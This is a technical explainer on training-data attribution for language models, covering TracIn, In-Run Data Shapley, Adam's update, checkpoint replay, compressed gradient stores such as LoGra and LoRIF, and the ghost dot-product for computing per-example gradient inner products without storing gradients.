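# Computing training-data attribution scores without storing per-example gradients

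## What an attribution score is, and why gradients are costly to store

Training data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a trained model's behavior. If a language model gives a wrong answer about a drug dose or becomes more willing to help with a crime, its developer wants to know which examples caused this, because deleting or rewriting them may fix the problem. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, list debugging, data curation, safety audits and the search for poisoned or contaminated data as uses for attribution. For example, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tries to trace a decline in a model's safety to the data that caused it.

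The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for a million examples takes a million further training runs, which is infeasible for a large model. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the scalable methods compare gradients instead.

The parameters of a neural network are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A training example is one item the network learns from, usually a passage of text for a language model. The loss on an example is a number that is high when the network predicts the example badly. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training takes many small steps. In each step, the training program draws a batch of examples, computes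 the gradient of their loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move.

An attribution score estimates how much one training example lowered the loss on one query example, which is the example whose loss the developer wants to explain. Many papers call the query the validation or test example, though Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that it need not come from a test set. A positive score means that the training example made the model better at predicting the query. If the query is a harmful answer that the model gave, the training examples with positive scores are the ones that contributed to it.

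### The score for one training step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest training rule. Write $w_t$ for the parameters before step $t$, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, $B_t$ for the batch, and $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$'s loss at $w_t$. The step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} g_i .$$

This formula adds the gradients of a batch, while most software averages them. The two agree if the formula's learning rate is the software's learning rate divided by the batch size. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses this convention.

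What does the step do to the loss $\ell$ on a query example $q$? For a small enough move the loss is close to a straight line, so its change is roughly the query's gradient $g_q$ times the move:

$$\ell(w_{t+1}, q) - \ell(w_t, q) \;\approx\; g_q \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t).$$

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Substituting the SGD step gives

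$$\ell(w_{t+1}, q) - \ell(w_t, q) \;\approx\; -\,\eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} g_q \cdot g_i .$$

The right-hand side is a sum with one term per training example, so we can divide the change in query loss among the examples. Example $i$ lowered the loss by about $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_i$, which is its score for the step.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the query gradient is $(2, -1)$, the learning rate is 0.01, and the three examples in a batch have gradients $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$. Their inner products with the query gradient are 2, −1 and 4. The step should therefore lower the query loss by about 0.05, with the three examples contributing 0.02, −0.01 and 0.04. The second example's score is negative because it moved the parameters in a direction that increases the query loss.

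The approximation drops terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate. Garima and colleagues tested its accuracy on a small network of 240,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. Over many training steps and 100 test images, the predicted change in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. For GPT-2, a small language model, Wang and colleagues found a typical relative error below 10%. Both tests concern plain SGD steps.

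Some methods alter the inner product before using it. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, divides it by the norms of both gradients, which turns it into a cosine. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that this is meant to stop long answers from dominating through the size of their gradients. Dividing by the norms may well improve a ranking, but a cosine is no longer a share of the change in loss, and the sum of cosines has no particular meaning.

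### Adding up the steps: TracIn

An example usually takes part in several steps of a run. Garima and colleagues add up its scores over all of them and call the result TracIn:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) \;=\; \sum_{t \,:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t \; \nabla \ell(w_t, q) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

Here $\nabla \ell(w_t, z)$ is the gradient of training example $z$ at the parameters of step $t$. Their own version for batches explicitly divides by the batch size. They call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

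The formula comes from an idealised version of training in which every step uses a single example. The influence of that example is then exactly the fall in the query loss over the steps that used it. Summed over the whole training set, these influences equal the query loss at the start of training minus the query loss at the end, because the losses in between cancel. When a step uses a batch, the measured fall in loss doesn't show how much each example contributed. The first-order formula avoids this problem because it is a sum over examples.

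TracIn treats the path of the training run as fixed. An example that changes the parameters at step 100 also changes every later gradient, but the score leaves out this indirect effect, so it does not estimate what would happen if someone removed the example and retrained. Garima and colleagues regard this as an advantage in one respect. If a training set holds several copies of a document, deleting one will probably change nothing, even though the copies together may have a large effect. TracIn credits each copy for the steps that used it. However, someone deciding what to delete may care more about the effect of the deletion.

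### The Shapley value of a training example

Papers on attribution often present their scores as Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the joint winnings of a group among its players. It requires a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to every possible subset of the players. The marginal contribution of player $z$ to a subset $S$ is the gain from adding $z$, that is $U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S)$. This gain generally depends on who is in $S$ already, so the Shapley value averages it, first over all subsets of a given size and then over all sizes:

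$$\phi_z(U) = \sum_{S \not\ni z} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!} \, \big[\, U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S) \,\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of players, $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$, and $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ (with $0! = 1$). The fraction is the weight that each subset receives from the two rounds of averaging. The Shapley value is the only rule with the following four properties. A player who never adds anything gets zero; interchangeable players get equal amounts; the amounts add up to the winnings of the full group; and the values for a sum of two utility functions are the sums of the separate values.

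In the original application to machine learning the players are training examples, and $U(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on $S$ alone. An exact calculation then needs a training run for every subset. Wang and colleagues also object that it measures an example's average worth to the training procedure, when the developer usually wants to know its contribution to the one model that exists. Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, shrinks the game to a single step. The players are the members of the batch, and the utility of a subset is the fall in query loss if only that subset had driven the update:

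$$U_t(S) = \ell(w_t, q) - \ell\Big(w_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in S} g_i,\; q\Big) \;\approx\; \eta_t \sum_{i \in S} g_q \cdot g_i .$$

The approximation is the same first-order one as before, and it makes the utility additive. Adding $z$ to any subset whatever raises the utility by $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_z$. The Shapley value averages marginal contributions, and an average of identical numbers is that number, so the Shapley value for the step is $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_z$. By the fourth property, the value for the whole run is the sum over steps, which is TracIn again. (Wang and colleagues call this sum TracIN-Ideal. In the original paper that name belongs to the exact, single-example version, a discrepancy that can confuse anyone reading the two side by side.)

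The Shapley derivation gives a principled reason for dividing the loss change in the obvious way, but it does not make the scores more accurate. With an additive utility, almost any sensible rule would produce the same scores. For example, leaving $z$ out of the step and recording the difference also gives $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_z$. The choice of the Shapley value matters only when the effects of examples no longer add up.

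### Which sign means helpful

The score $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_i$ is positive for helpful examples. Published formulas often have the opposite sign, sometimes in papers whose text still treats positive values as good. Wang and colleagues define the utility of a step as the loss after it minus the loss before it, so their formula begins with $-\eta_t$ and gives helpful examples negative values. Yet in their filtering experiment they discard the documents with negative values as harmful, which makes sense only under the opposite convention. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), Ding, Zhang and colleagues have the same minus sign in their main formula and also treat the lowest-scoring examples as the least useful. In *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022), the sign flips between the explanation of TracIn and its definition a few lines later.

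This doesn't necessarily mean the experiments were wrong, since the code may well use the sensible sign. But anyone who implements a formula straight from a paper can end up with an inverted ranking and then delete the best data. A quick test for SGD scores is to use a training example as its own query. The inner product of a gradient with itself is a sum of squares, so if positive means helpful, the score cannot be negative.

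### What it would take to store the gradients

TracIn computes only one inner product per example per step, but the vectors it multiplies are gradients, which have one entry per parameter. The gradient of a single example is therefore as large as the whole model.

GPT-2 small, on which both Wang's and Ding's groups ran experiments, has 124 million parameters. Each entry of its gradient takes four bytes when stored as a 32-bit number.

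| What to store | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 124 million × 4 bytes | about 0.5 GB |
| One gradient for each example in a batch of 16 | 16 × 0.5 GB | about 8 GB |
| One gradient for each of a million examples | 1,000,000 × 0.5 GB | about 500 TB |

Ordinary training doesn't require storing a gradient for each example because it uses only their sum over the batch, a single list that takes 0.5 GB regardless of batch size. But attribution requires the individual gradients, which can't be recovered from the sum.

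A measurement by Ding and colleagues agrees with the middle row. They trained GPT-2 small in batches of 16 on one graphics processor. Memory use peaked at 5,179 MB in normal training and at 12,965 MB when the program computed every example's gradient separately. The increase of 7,786 MB is close to the 7,936 MB that the arithmetic above gives for sixteen gradients. Ding and colleagues attribute the increase to sixteen gradients plus sixteen copies of the optimiser's records. But those records hold two numbers per parameter, and sixteen full copies in 32-bit numbers would have taken about 16 GB by themselves, so the gradients alone seem to account for the increase.

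Eight gigabytes is inconvenient on a modern processor, but five hundred terabytes is much harder to handle, and that covers only one gradient per example at one moment of training. Gradients change as the parameters change, so a full TracIn sum over a run that visits every example ten times needs ten times as many gradients. Storage also grows with model size. Li and colleagues scored 3.8 million examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. With 32-bit numbers, each gradient takes 280 GB, and the full set would take about a million terabytes. They stored heavily compressed gradients instead. Using 16-bit numbers only halves these storage figures.

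The scores take far less space than the gradients, and a million of them for one query fit in 4 MB. The gradients are only an intermediate product, and the calculation can avoid forming them. The ghost dot-product computes the inner product of two gradients from quantities already available during backpropagation, the layer-by-layer procedure software uses to compute gradients.

### Adam's update

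So far we have assumed training with SGD, but developers more often use Adam or one of its variants. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) lists Adam among the most common optimisers of its kind. Wang and colleagues assumed SGD in their derivation, but they trained their GPT-2 model with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and used the SGD formula as a stand-in.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the rule as follows. Let $G_t$ be the average gradient of the batch at step $t$, counting steps from 1. Adam keeps two running averages, each with one entry per parameter:

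$$m_t = (1 - \beta_1)\, G_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}$$

and

$$v_t = (1 - \beta_2)\, G_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1} .$$

The list $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, and $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, taken entry by entry. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly the averages forget; Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small in the early steps. Adam corrects this by dividing $m_t$ by $1 - \beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1 - \beta_2^t$, which gives the corrected averages $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. Here $\beta_1^t$ and $\beta_2^t$ are powers, so the correction fades as $t$ grows. The parameters then move by

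$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

again entry by entry, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, that prevents division by zero. Papers on attribution often leave out the correction for the early steps, as Ding and colleagues do, and write $m_t$ and $v_t$ directly in the last formula.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ gives each parameter its own effective learning rate. It also makes the update non-linear in the gradient, because the current gradient appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Kingma and Ba note that, with $\epsilon$ set to zero, multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged. At the first step, $\hat m_1$ equals $G_1$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ equals its absolute value, so (ignoring $\epsilon$) each parameter with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly the learning rate, $\eta_1$.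 Suppose two examples have gradients 1 and 3 for some parameter. Either one alone would move it by $\eta_1$, and so would the two together. The derivation of the score relied on the joint effect being the sum of the separate effects, which is not true here. The linearised Adam score of Ding and colleagues replaces the update with an approximation that is linear in each example's gradient.

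## Deciding when to score and what to keep

TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley are in-run scores, which are sums over the steps of one training run. Each term needs gradients at parameters that the next step overwrites, so anyone who wants these scores has to decide before training what to compute or save.

### Scoring during the run

Scoring during training requires the least storage, because the program keeps only one number for each pair of training example and query. At each step it computes the inner products for the batch, adds them to running totals and discards the rest. Wang and colleagues found that training with scoring took about as long as ordinary training and was more than thirty times faster than computing each example's gradient separately.

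Computation grows with the number of queries, because a query's gradient changes whenever the parameters do, so every query has to pass through the network at every step. One query adds little to a batch of 16, but 100 queries raise the number of examples processed per step from 16 to 116. In a pretraining run with batches of a thousand, the same 100 queries increase that number by only about a tenth. Storage is less of a problem because scores can be summed across queries, so a developer who cares only about the total over a test set can keep a single number per training example.

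The main drawback is that the queries must exist before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) calls this a key limitation because developers sometimes define their validation set only after training. Garima and colleagues considered their idealised score impractical for the same reason. Wang and colleagues reply that public benchmarks, competitions and regulatory requirements often fix the queries in advance. That seems right for data curation, where the aim is usually to do well on a known test. But queries fixed in advance don't help a developer whose released model has given a harmful answer that nobody anticipated. The developer could have scored similar answers written beforehand, but those scores would be useful only to the extent that the written answers resembled the real one.

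### Replaying saved checkpoints

Training programs commonly save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at regular intervals. Garima and colleagues use them to approximate the step-by-step sum after training:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, q) \;=\; \eta_1\, g_q^{(1)} \cdot g_z^{(1)} \;+\; \dots \;+\; \eta_k\, g_q^{(k)} \cdot g_z^{(k)} .$$

Here $k$ is the number of checkpoints, $g_q^{(i)}$ and $g_z^{(i)}$ are the gradients of the query and the training example at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the interval before that checkpoint. The derivation assumes that this rate is constant within the interval and that training visits every example exactly once between checkpoints. It then uses the next checkpoint's parameters in place of those at the step where training used the example.

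The second assumption fails badly for a language model that sees each document once. Such a document took part in one step, yet the formula credits it at every checkpoint. If the developer has recorded the order of the data, they can approximate the in-run score more closely by keeping only the term for the checkpoint that followed the document's step. This also requires only one gradient per document instead of $k$. Garima and colleagues also interpret the full formula as the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Under that interpretation, it is reasonable to ignore the order, which would differ in another run anyway, and even to score examples that were never in the training set.

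The choice of checkpoints also matters. In Garima and colleagues' digit-recognition network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint. The loss had flattened by the end, so the gradients were small. Checkpoints from periods of rapid improvement also did better than the same number of evenly spaced ones. Using several checkpoints is better than using one because a network learns different things at different times. When the same group searched for wrong labels in an image dataset, scores from the checkpoint at epoch 30 (the thirtieth pass through the data) helped find more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from epoch 150 helped find more mislabelled trucks. Recent work still uses only a few checkpoints. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses five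 or six per run for its language models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. Error also arises when the formula does not match the optimiser, batches, data order, learning-rate schedule or other details of training, for example when the SGD formula is applied to a run that used Adam. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) calls this config-level error. Saving Adam's two running averages with each checkpoint triples the checkpoint's size but allows a later correction.

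Checkpoints take little storage, about 4 GB for eight checkpoints of GPT-2 small, but recomputing the gradients is expensive. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one pass over the training data to compute gradients costs about as much as one epoch of training, often more than a million dollars for a large language model. The full formula with five checkpoints requires five such passes. A developer can use the same passes for all the queries at hand, but must repeat them for any query that arrives later. Shortlisting documents that share words with the query can save money, though Choe and colleagues caution that this may miss influential documents that are related only in meaning.

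### Storing compressed gradients

If queries keep arriving, it makes more sense to compute each training gradient once and keep a compressed version. The usual tool is random projection. Let $n$ be the length of a gradient, and let $P$ be a table of random numbers with $k$ rows and $n$ columns, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$. Multiplying a gradient $g$ by $P$ gives a vector $Pg$ of only $k$ numbers. If the entries of $P$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $1/k$, then for any two gradients $g$ and $h$

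$$(Pg) \cdot (Ph) \;\approx\; g \cdot h ,$$

and the two sides are equal on average over random choices of $P$. The typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the product of the two gradients' norms (their lengths as geometric vectors). With 4,096 numbers that is 1/64 of the product. Strongly aligned gradients survive this, but a weak relation between two large gradients can disappear in the noise.

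The projection table itself is a problem. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected numbers, Choe and colleagues calculate that it would take 128 TB. Their method, LoGra, avoids this by using the structure of a layer's gradient, which is a sum over the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) of products of two short vectors: the layer's input $a_t$ and the gradient $b_t$ of the loss with respect to its output. LoGra projects each vector separately with a small table and multiplies the results:

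$$\tilde G \;=\; \sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\, b_t)(P_{\text{in}}\, a_t)^\top .$$

If both projected vectors have 64 entries, $\tilde G$ is a 64-by-64 table of 4,096 numbers. The program never forms the full gradient, and the projection tables shrink from 128 TB to about 1 GB. The shortcut can add noise. If two tokens have nearly the same input to a layer but unrelated output gradients, the error for that layer is closer to 1/8 than to 1/64 of the product of the norms, because only the 64 numbers on the output side differ much between the tokens.

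*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) applied the same two-sided projection to an entire pretraining set. Its method, TrackStar, keeps 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, which takes 87 TB. As the vectors grew to that length, results almost stopped improving for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. They were still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the group had no room for longer vectors.

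Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text. The store took 3.5 TB, and one graphics processor could fill it in about 59 hours, at 4,696 tokens per second. With 256 queries at once, LoGra then scored 79,004 pairs of training and query examples per second. EK-FAC, which recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries, scored 12.2, and the paper's reported speed-up of up to 6,500 times comes from this comparison. With four queries at once, LoGra scored about 1,600 pairs per second, which is still 130 times faster than EK-FAC. At the prices the paper quotes, answering 256 queries with EK-FAC would cost about $45,000, while keeping LoGra's store costs about $75 a month.

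*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the compression, based on the observation that many entries of a single example's gradient are zero or unimportant. It keeps a subset of the entries, which can be chosen at random, and then adds each one, with a random sign, to one of the $k$ slots of a shorter vector (a CountSketch). FactGraSS, the version for linear layers, selects entries from the layer's input and from the gradient at its output before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient.

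The abstract of *GRASS* reports throughput up to 165% higher than LoGra's on an 8-billion-parameter model, but that figure covers only the compression step. Computing and saving the compressed gradients, which is what a user waits for, became about 17% faster. With 4,096 numbers per layer, LoGra takes about 136 microseconds per token in total, and compression accounts for roughly 37 of them. FactGraSS cuts the 37 to 14, but the forward and backward passes take as long as before. It also stores vectors of the same length as LoGra's, so it saves no disk space.

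The size of the store also affects speed. Li and colleagues timed LoGra on GPT-2 small with 233,000 training sequences and found that reading the store from disk took 96% of the 211 seconds needed per batch of queries. Their method, LoRIF, approximates each projected table $\tilde G$ by the product of two vectors, $u v^\top$, so a 64-by-64 table takes 128 numbers to store instead of 4,096. The inner product of two such tables is $(u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$, which can be computed without rebuilding the tables. At the same projection size, this cut the time to 11 seconds, and compressing the information about the loss's curvature cut it to 7, with some loss of accuracy.

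LoRIF can recover the accuracy by projecting less aggressively or keeping more pairs of vectors per layer. The table shows results from Li and colleagues at matched accuracy (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB). The last column is the rank correlation between the effects the scores predict and those measured by retraining on random halves of the data.

| Method | Size of store | Time per batch of queries | Agreement with retraining |
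|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGra, large | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, 16 pairs per layer | 256 GiB | 166 s | 0.31 |
| LoGra, small | 64 GiB | 16 s | 0.14 |
| LoRIF, 1 pair per layer | 4 GiB | 3 s | 0.14 |

LoRIF needs about a sixteenth of LoGra's storage at low accuracy but almost half at high accuracy. On a 70-billion-parameter model, it found examples that were more influential than LoGra's while using less than a fifth of the storage. In that test, Li and colleagues measured influence by how much more probable the query's answer became after one more training step on the top-ranked examples.

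### What a gradient store leaves out

These stores usually hold gradients from the finished model only. One inner product at the end of training is a poor substitute for a sum over the run. Chang and colleagues suggest that facts learned early may leave only small gradients by then. LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF instead compute influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining. They place an approximate inverse of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, between the two gradients. Without this correction, inner products from a store as large as LoGra's scored only 0.06 for agreement with retraining on GPT-2 small.

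A developer can also fill the store during training. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) compresses each example's gradient in the backward pass that training already performs. This added 2.6% to fine-tuning time for a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.7% and 27.0% for the fastest setting of LoGra's own software. The experiments covered LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added layers and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A developer who also saves checkpoints could approximate the in-run sum without a second pass over the training data by computing a later query's gradient at the checkpoint nearest to each stored gradient.

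Storing gradients permanently fixes some choices, including how much each part of a document counts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. In one difficult test, with 50 documents per fact and decoys worded like the query, plain inner products recovered 1% of the right documents. The group recovered all of them by counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document and switching to a loss that does not shrink the gradients of confidently predicted tokens. The new score no longer estimates a share of the loss change, since the model did not train on that loss, but it finds sources better. Both changes remain possible if we keep checkpoints, but not if we keep only whole-document gradients, because these are sums that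 cannot be split into tokens afterwards.

### Answering queries with forward passes only

All the methods so far run a backward pass to get each query's gradient. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, want to avoid this for models that answer billions of queries, for instance when a developer pays a publisher according to how much its articles contributed to each answer.

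Their method starts from the trained parameters $w^*$. For each training example $b$ it runs a short stretch of further training twice, once with slightly more weight on $b$ and once with slightly less, and saves the resulting shifts in the parameters, $\Delta_b^+$ and $\Delta_b^-$. To score a query, it evaluates the model's output $F$ under both sets of shifted parameters:

$$s(b, q) = \frac{F(q;\, w^* + \Delta_b^+) - F(q;\, w^* + \Delta_b^-)}{2\varepsilon / N},$$

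where $\varepsilon$ sets the change in weight and $N$ is the number of training examples. As the extra training gets longer, the shifts take the curvature of the loss into account, and the score approaches an influence function. If $F$ is the loss, helpful examples get negative scores, because extra weight on them lowers it.

The approach looks hard to scale. Each shift is as large as the model, which brings back the storage problem that compression was meant to solve. One variant keeps a single shift per example and reverses its sign, but this only halves the space. In Ma and Nyarko's test, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps of extra training, so a million examples with two shifts each would need some 400 million steps.

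Even the saving in computation per query is doubtful. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so computing a query's gradient takes about as much as three forward passes, however many stored gradients it is then compared with. The forward-only method needs two forward passes for every example or source, so it takes more computation once there are two sources. It may still suit a system that cannot run backward passes. Ma and Nyarko tested it on a digit-recognition network with 110,000 parameters, where it matched or beat existing methods.

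### A sizing example

Suppose a developer has a million training examples, 100 queries and a model with 8 billion parameters, and stores everything as 32-bit numbers. Each projected gradient has 65,536 entries, as in TrackStar, and is made up of sixteen 64-by-64 tables.

| What to keep | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for 100 queries | 1,000,000 × 100 × 4 bytes | 0.4 GB |
| One pair of vectors per table, as in LoRIF | 1,000,000 × 16 × 128 × 4 bytes | 8 GB |
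| Eight checkpoints | 8 × 8 billion × 4 bytes | 256 GB |
| Projected gradients | 1,000,000 × 65,536 × 4 bytes | 262 GB |
| Full gradients | 1,000,000 × 8 billion × 4 bytes | 32,000 TB |

The scores take about 1/650 of the space of the projected gradients, but they cover only those 100 queries. Reading the projected gradients takes about a minute and a half per batch of queries at around 3 GB per second, the disk speed implied by Li and colleagues' timings. Storing the projected gradients at all eight checkpoints would take 2.1 TB, which is still practical, but requires eight passes over the data. Computing time is likely to be a bigger obstacle than disk space for a dataset of this size, but both are obstacles with hundreds of millions of examples.

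| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The queries are known before training starts | Score during the run, and save a few checkpoints in case other questions come up |
| Training is over, checkpoints exist, and there is one set of queries | Replay the checkpoints with all the queries together |
| New queries will keep arriving | Store compressed gradients |
| Fine-tuning is about to start and the queries are unknown | Store compressed gradients during training, along with checkpoints |
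| Only the finished model is available | Compute influence functions from its gradients, and store these if more queries will follow |
| The model is small, there are very few sources, and backward passes are impossible at query time | Consider the forward-only method |

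## Computing all the inner products in one backward pass

A layer's gradient is a sum of products of two short vectors. LoGra and its successors use this structure to compress gradients. The ghost dot-product of Wang and colleagues uses it to compute inner products without compression, so the results are exact apart from rounding.

### The rule for a linear layer

Most of a language model's parameters belong to linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input vector $a$, the activation, by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output $s = Wa$. The backward pass computes the output gradient $b$, which contains the derivative of the example's loss with respect to each entry of $s$. The weight $W_{jk}$ contributes $W_{jk} a_k$ to $s_j$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is $b_j a_k$. The loss gradient with respect to $W$ is therefore the outer product $b a^\top$.

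Take two examples with gradients $G_1 = b_1 a_1^\top$ and $G_2 = b_2 a_2^\top$. Their inner product is

$$G_1 \cdot G_2 \;=\; \sum_{j,k} (b_{1j}\, a_{1k})(b_{2j}\, a_{2k})$$

$$=\; \Big(\sum_k a_{1k}\, a_{2k}\Big)\Big(\sum_j b_{1j}\, b_{2j}\Big) \;=\; (a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2).$$

The second line only regroups the factors. For a check with numbers, let $a_1 = (1,2)$, $b_1 = (3,1)$, $a_2 = (2,1)$ and $b_2 = (1,-1)$. Then $a_1 \cdot a_2 = 4$ and $b_1 \cdot b_2 = 2$, which gives 8. The full gradients are

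$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying them entry by entry gives $6 + 6 - 2 - 2 = 8$ as well.

One of the linear layers in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so its gradient has about 2.4 million entries. Computing the inner product of two such gradients directly takes one multiplication per entry, while the two short inner products take only 3,840 in total.

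The rule also helps interpret a score. If the activations of two examples are perpendicular, the layer contributes nothing to it, however similar the output gradients are. If the activations are similar but the output gradients point in opposite directions, the contribution is negative.

The gradient of the whole model is the concatenation of the layers' gradients, so the inner product for the model is the sum of the inner products for the layers.

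### Texts with many tokens

For a text, the gradient is a sum of such outer products, one for each token: $G = \sum_t b_t a_t^\top$. Multiplying out two such sums gives one term for every pair of tokens, with one token from each text:

$$G_1 \cdot G_2 \;=\; \sum_{t} \sum_{u} (a_{1,t} \cdot a_{2,u})(b_{1,t} \cdot b_{2,u}).$$

For each text $i$, the program stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix $A_i$ and the output gradients as the rows of a matrix $B_i$. If the two texts have $T_1$ and $T_2$ tokens, $A_1 A_2^\top$ and $B_1 B_2^\top$ are both $T_1$-by-$T_2$ matrices. The program multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.

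Suppose we add a second token to each of the examples above, with $a = (0,1)$ and $b = (1,0)$ in the first text and $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,2)$ in the second. The two tables are then

$$A_1 A_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_1 B_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the inner product is $8 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 11$. Pairing only tokens at the same position would give 8, which is wrong.

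*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) notes that, for gradient norms, general software for multiplying tensors can find this order of multiplication automatically. However, the paper's formula for text squares the result one time too many. One line of Wang and colleagues' derivation has activations where the output gradients belong, but their final formula is correct.

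The method needs two $T$-by-$T$ tables for each pair of texts. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) calls this method the ghost inner product and counts about $4T^2w$ arithmetic operations per pair for a layer with $w$ inputs and $w$ outputs. For long texts, multiplying in a different order takes fewer operations.

### From gradient norms to inner products

The idea began with *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015), which computes the norm of every example's gradient so that training can, for instance, sample examples with large gradients more often. The squared norm is the inner product of a gradient with itself, so for a linear layer with one input vector it equals $|a|^2 |b|^2$. Running backpropagation separately for each example would give the same norms, but it would roughly double the arithmetic and lose the speedup from processing examples in a batch. In a network of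 width $p$, Goodfellow's method adds only about $1/p$ as many operations as backpropagation uses.

The method became important for differential privacy, a guarantee that a trained model depends very little on any single training example. To provide this guarantee, the training program clips the gradients, shrinking any whose norm exceeds a set limit, and then adds noise to their sum. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) describes a way that Lee and Kifer found in 2020 to compute the clipped sum without storing every example's full gradient. Once the program knows the norms, it multiplies each example's loss by the right clipping factor and runs a second backward pass, which yields the clipped sum. To find the norms, Lee and Kifer still formed the per-example gradients of one layer at a time. For GPT-2's table of token embeddings, that takes about 1.5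 GB of memory for ten examples.

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* removed this last step by applying the $T$-by-$T$ formula to a text and itself. It called the method ghost clipping because the gradient is never formed. On a processor with 24 GB of memory, ghost clipping could fit at least one example for GPT-2 large, while Opacus, PyTorch's library for private training, could not. Ghost clipping also processed about 10% more examples per unit of time than Lee and Kifer's method. Opacus later adopted it, and PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* reports a test on the last layers of BERT, an older language model, with batches of 32. Private training used 1,142 MB when the program stored every gradient and 362 MB with ghost clipping, while ordinary training used 236 MB.

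In *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) eliminated the second backward pass with a technique they call book-keeping. It saves the output gradients from the first pass and computes the clipped sum from them and the activations. Goodfellow had already sketched this step in a short note on extensions of his method.

To compute attribution scores, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the two copies of the training example in the ghost clipping formula with the query. *In-Loop Meta-Learning with Gradient-Alignment Reward* (2021) had already used activations and output gradients to compute the inner product of each example's gradient with the gradient of a batch, though its method had to form the batch gradient first.

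For private training, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate per-example gradient norms with random vectors because exact methods take too much memory for long texts. The same kind of estimate works for inner products, but it adds some noise to the scores.

### The procedure for one training step

The program appends the query to the training batch and runs the forward pass, keeping every layer's activations. It then runs one backward pass on the sum of all the losses, including the query's. Only example $i$'s loss depends on example $i$'s outputs, so the gradient of the summed loss with respect to those outputs is $b_i$. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore provide every example's activations and output gradients.

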